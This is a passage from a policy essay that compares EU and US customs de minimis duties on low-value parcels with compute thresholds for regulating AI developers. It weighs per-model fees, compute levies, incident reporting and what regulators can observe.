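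The European Commission has had to check every month since October whether sellers are diverting trade to avoid the flat duty. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the €3 applies to goods sold through IOSS and to postal parcels, while other goods pay the ordinary tariff. At a 12 percent duty, a €9 shirt sent outside both systems would owe €1.08 instead of €3. The ordinary tariff is cheaper for any such item worth less than

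€3 ÷ 0.12 = €25

Leaving IOSS has its own drawback, because someone then has to pay the VAT when the parcel arrives. Leaving may also bring less benefit than the regulation suggests, since the Commission's guidance describes the flat duty as applying under every VAT scheme.

The Commission does not appear to have published any findings from these checks. If it finds diversion, it can propose applying the €3 duty to all parcels worth up to €150. This would not address the move to bulk shipments, which the Dutch customs service regards as an improvement.

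### A small charge on computation

A flat fee for each AI model would fall hardest on the smallest projects, as the €3 duty falls hardest on the cheapest goods. A $1,000 fee would be trivial for a $14 million training run but five times the cost of a student's $200 experiment. Developers could also dispute what counts as a separate model, as sellers can with separate items.

A levy proportional to computation would avoid both problems. At 1 percent of the rental price, the levy on a run of 10²⁵ operations would be about $140,000. A developer would gain nothing by splitting it into ten runs of 10²⁴, because the levy on each would be $14,000 and the total would be the same.

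Money from the levy could pay for inspectors, much as the handling fee pays for customs checks. But unlike a duty, which settles what an importer owes, the levy wouldn't make a dangerous model safe. It would also fall on harmless work such as weather forecasting unless officials could distinguish that work from AI training, and owners would have to meter the chips they use themselves.

### Ending the exemption

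The United States went furthest by suspending its exemption, and the suspension covered all countries for the last four months of 2025. That year, U.S. Customs and Border Protection collected more than $1 billion on 246 million parcels that would once have been exempt, or just over $4 a parcel. At the 2024 rate, that many parcels would have arrived in only 66 days. Unless the count omits many parcels, the trade shrank sharply or moved to other kinds of entry.

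If each parcel had needed the $23.19 in fees that Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimated, importers would have paid about $5.7 billion in fees on parcels that brought the government $1 billion in revenue. Actual fees were probably lower, since carriers had reason to find cheaper ways of filing entries.

Abolishing a compute threshold would mean applying its requirements to every model, which is impractical for safety testing. Spending a week evaluating each of the 80,000 modified Llama models on the Hugging Face website would take nearly 1,700 person-years. Software can calculate the duty on a shirt from its price and product code, but it can't determine from a form whether a model is dangerous.

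Lawmakers could still remove the threshold for duties that require little work unless something goes wrong. If SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents applied to every developer, a start-up would have to file a report if its small model broke into a hospital's computers, but a student whose model did nothing unusual would not. The state would have to define an incident narrowly enough to avoid thousands of trivial reports, and tell small developers about the duty. California's November recommendation of baseline standards for all AI companies could lead to such rules.

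### What a regulator has to see

Every imported parcel crosses a border, where an officer can stop it, but a developer can train, copy and use a model inside one building without it passing through any similar checkpoint. Remedies that depend on seeing every unit are therefore harder to apply to models than to parcels, even though there are far fewer models.

| Remedy for compute | What the regulator has to see | Could it see this? |
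|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for biology models | Each model's training data | Only if developers disclose the data or inspectors can examine them |
| Short registration | Every model above a low minimum | Mostly, if published; often not, if kept secret |
| Company threshold | The accounts and plans of large developers | Yes, with a power to inspect them |
| Cloud customer checks | Large rentals at every provider | Yes, if governments require reports and cooperate |
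| Levy on computation | Chip-hours, rented and owned | Rented ones from bills; owned ones only with metering |
| Incident reports from every developer | Serious incidents | Sometimes, because victims may report them too |
| Full duties for every model | Every model | No |

Company thresholds and cloud customer checks look the most practical because they rely on a small number of large businesses that already keep accounts and send bills. The two would work well together, since a company threshold covers developers that own large numbers of chips and customer checks cover smaller developers that rent them.

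A developer could still escape both by buying a modest number of chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 500 H100s would cost $15 million. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for stricter obligations but more than DeepSeek used to train V3. No cloud company would have a record of the work, so a regulator would have to learn of it from the chip seller, the electricity supplier or someone who worked for the developer.
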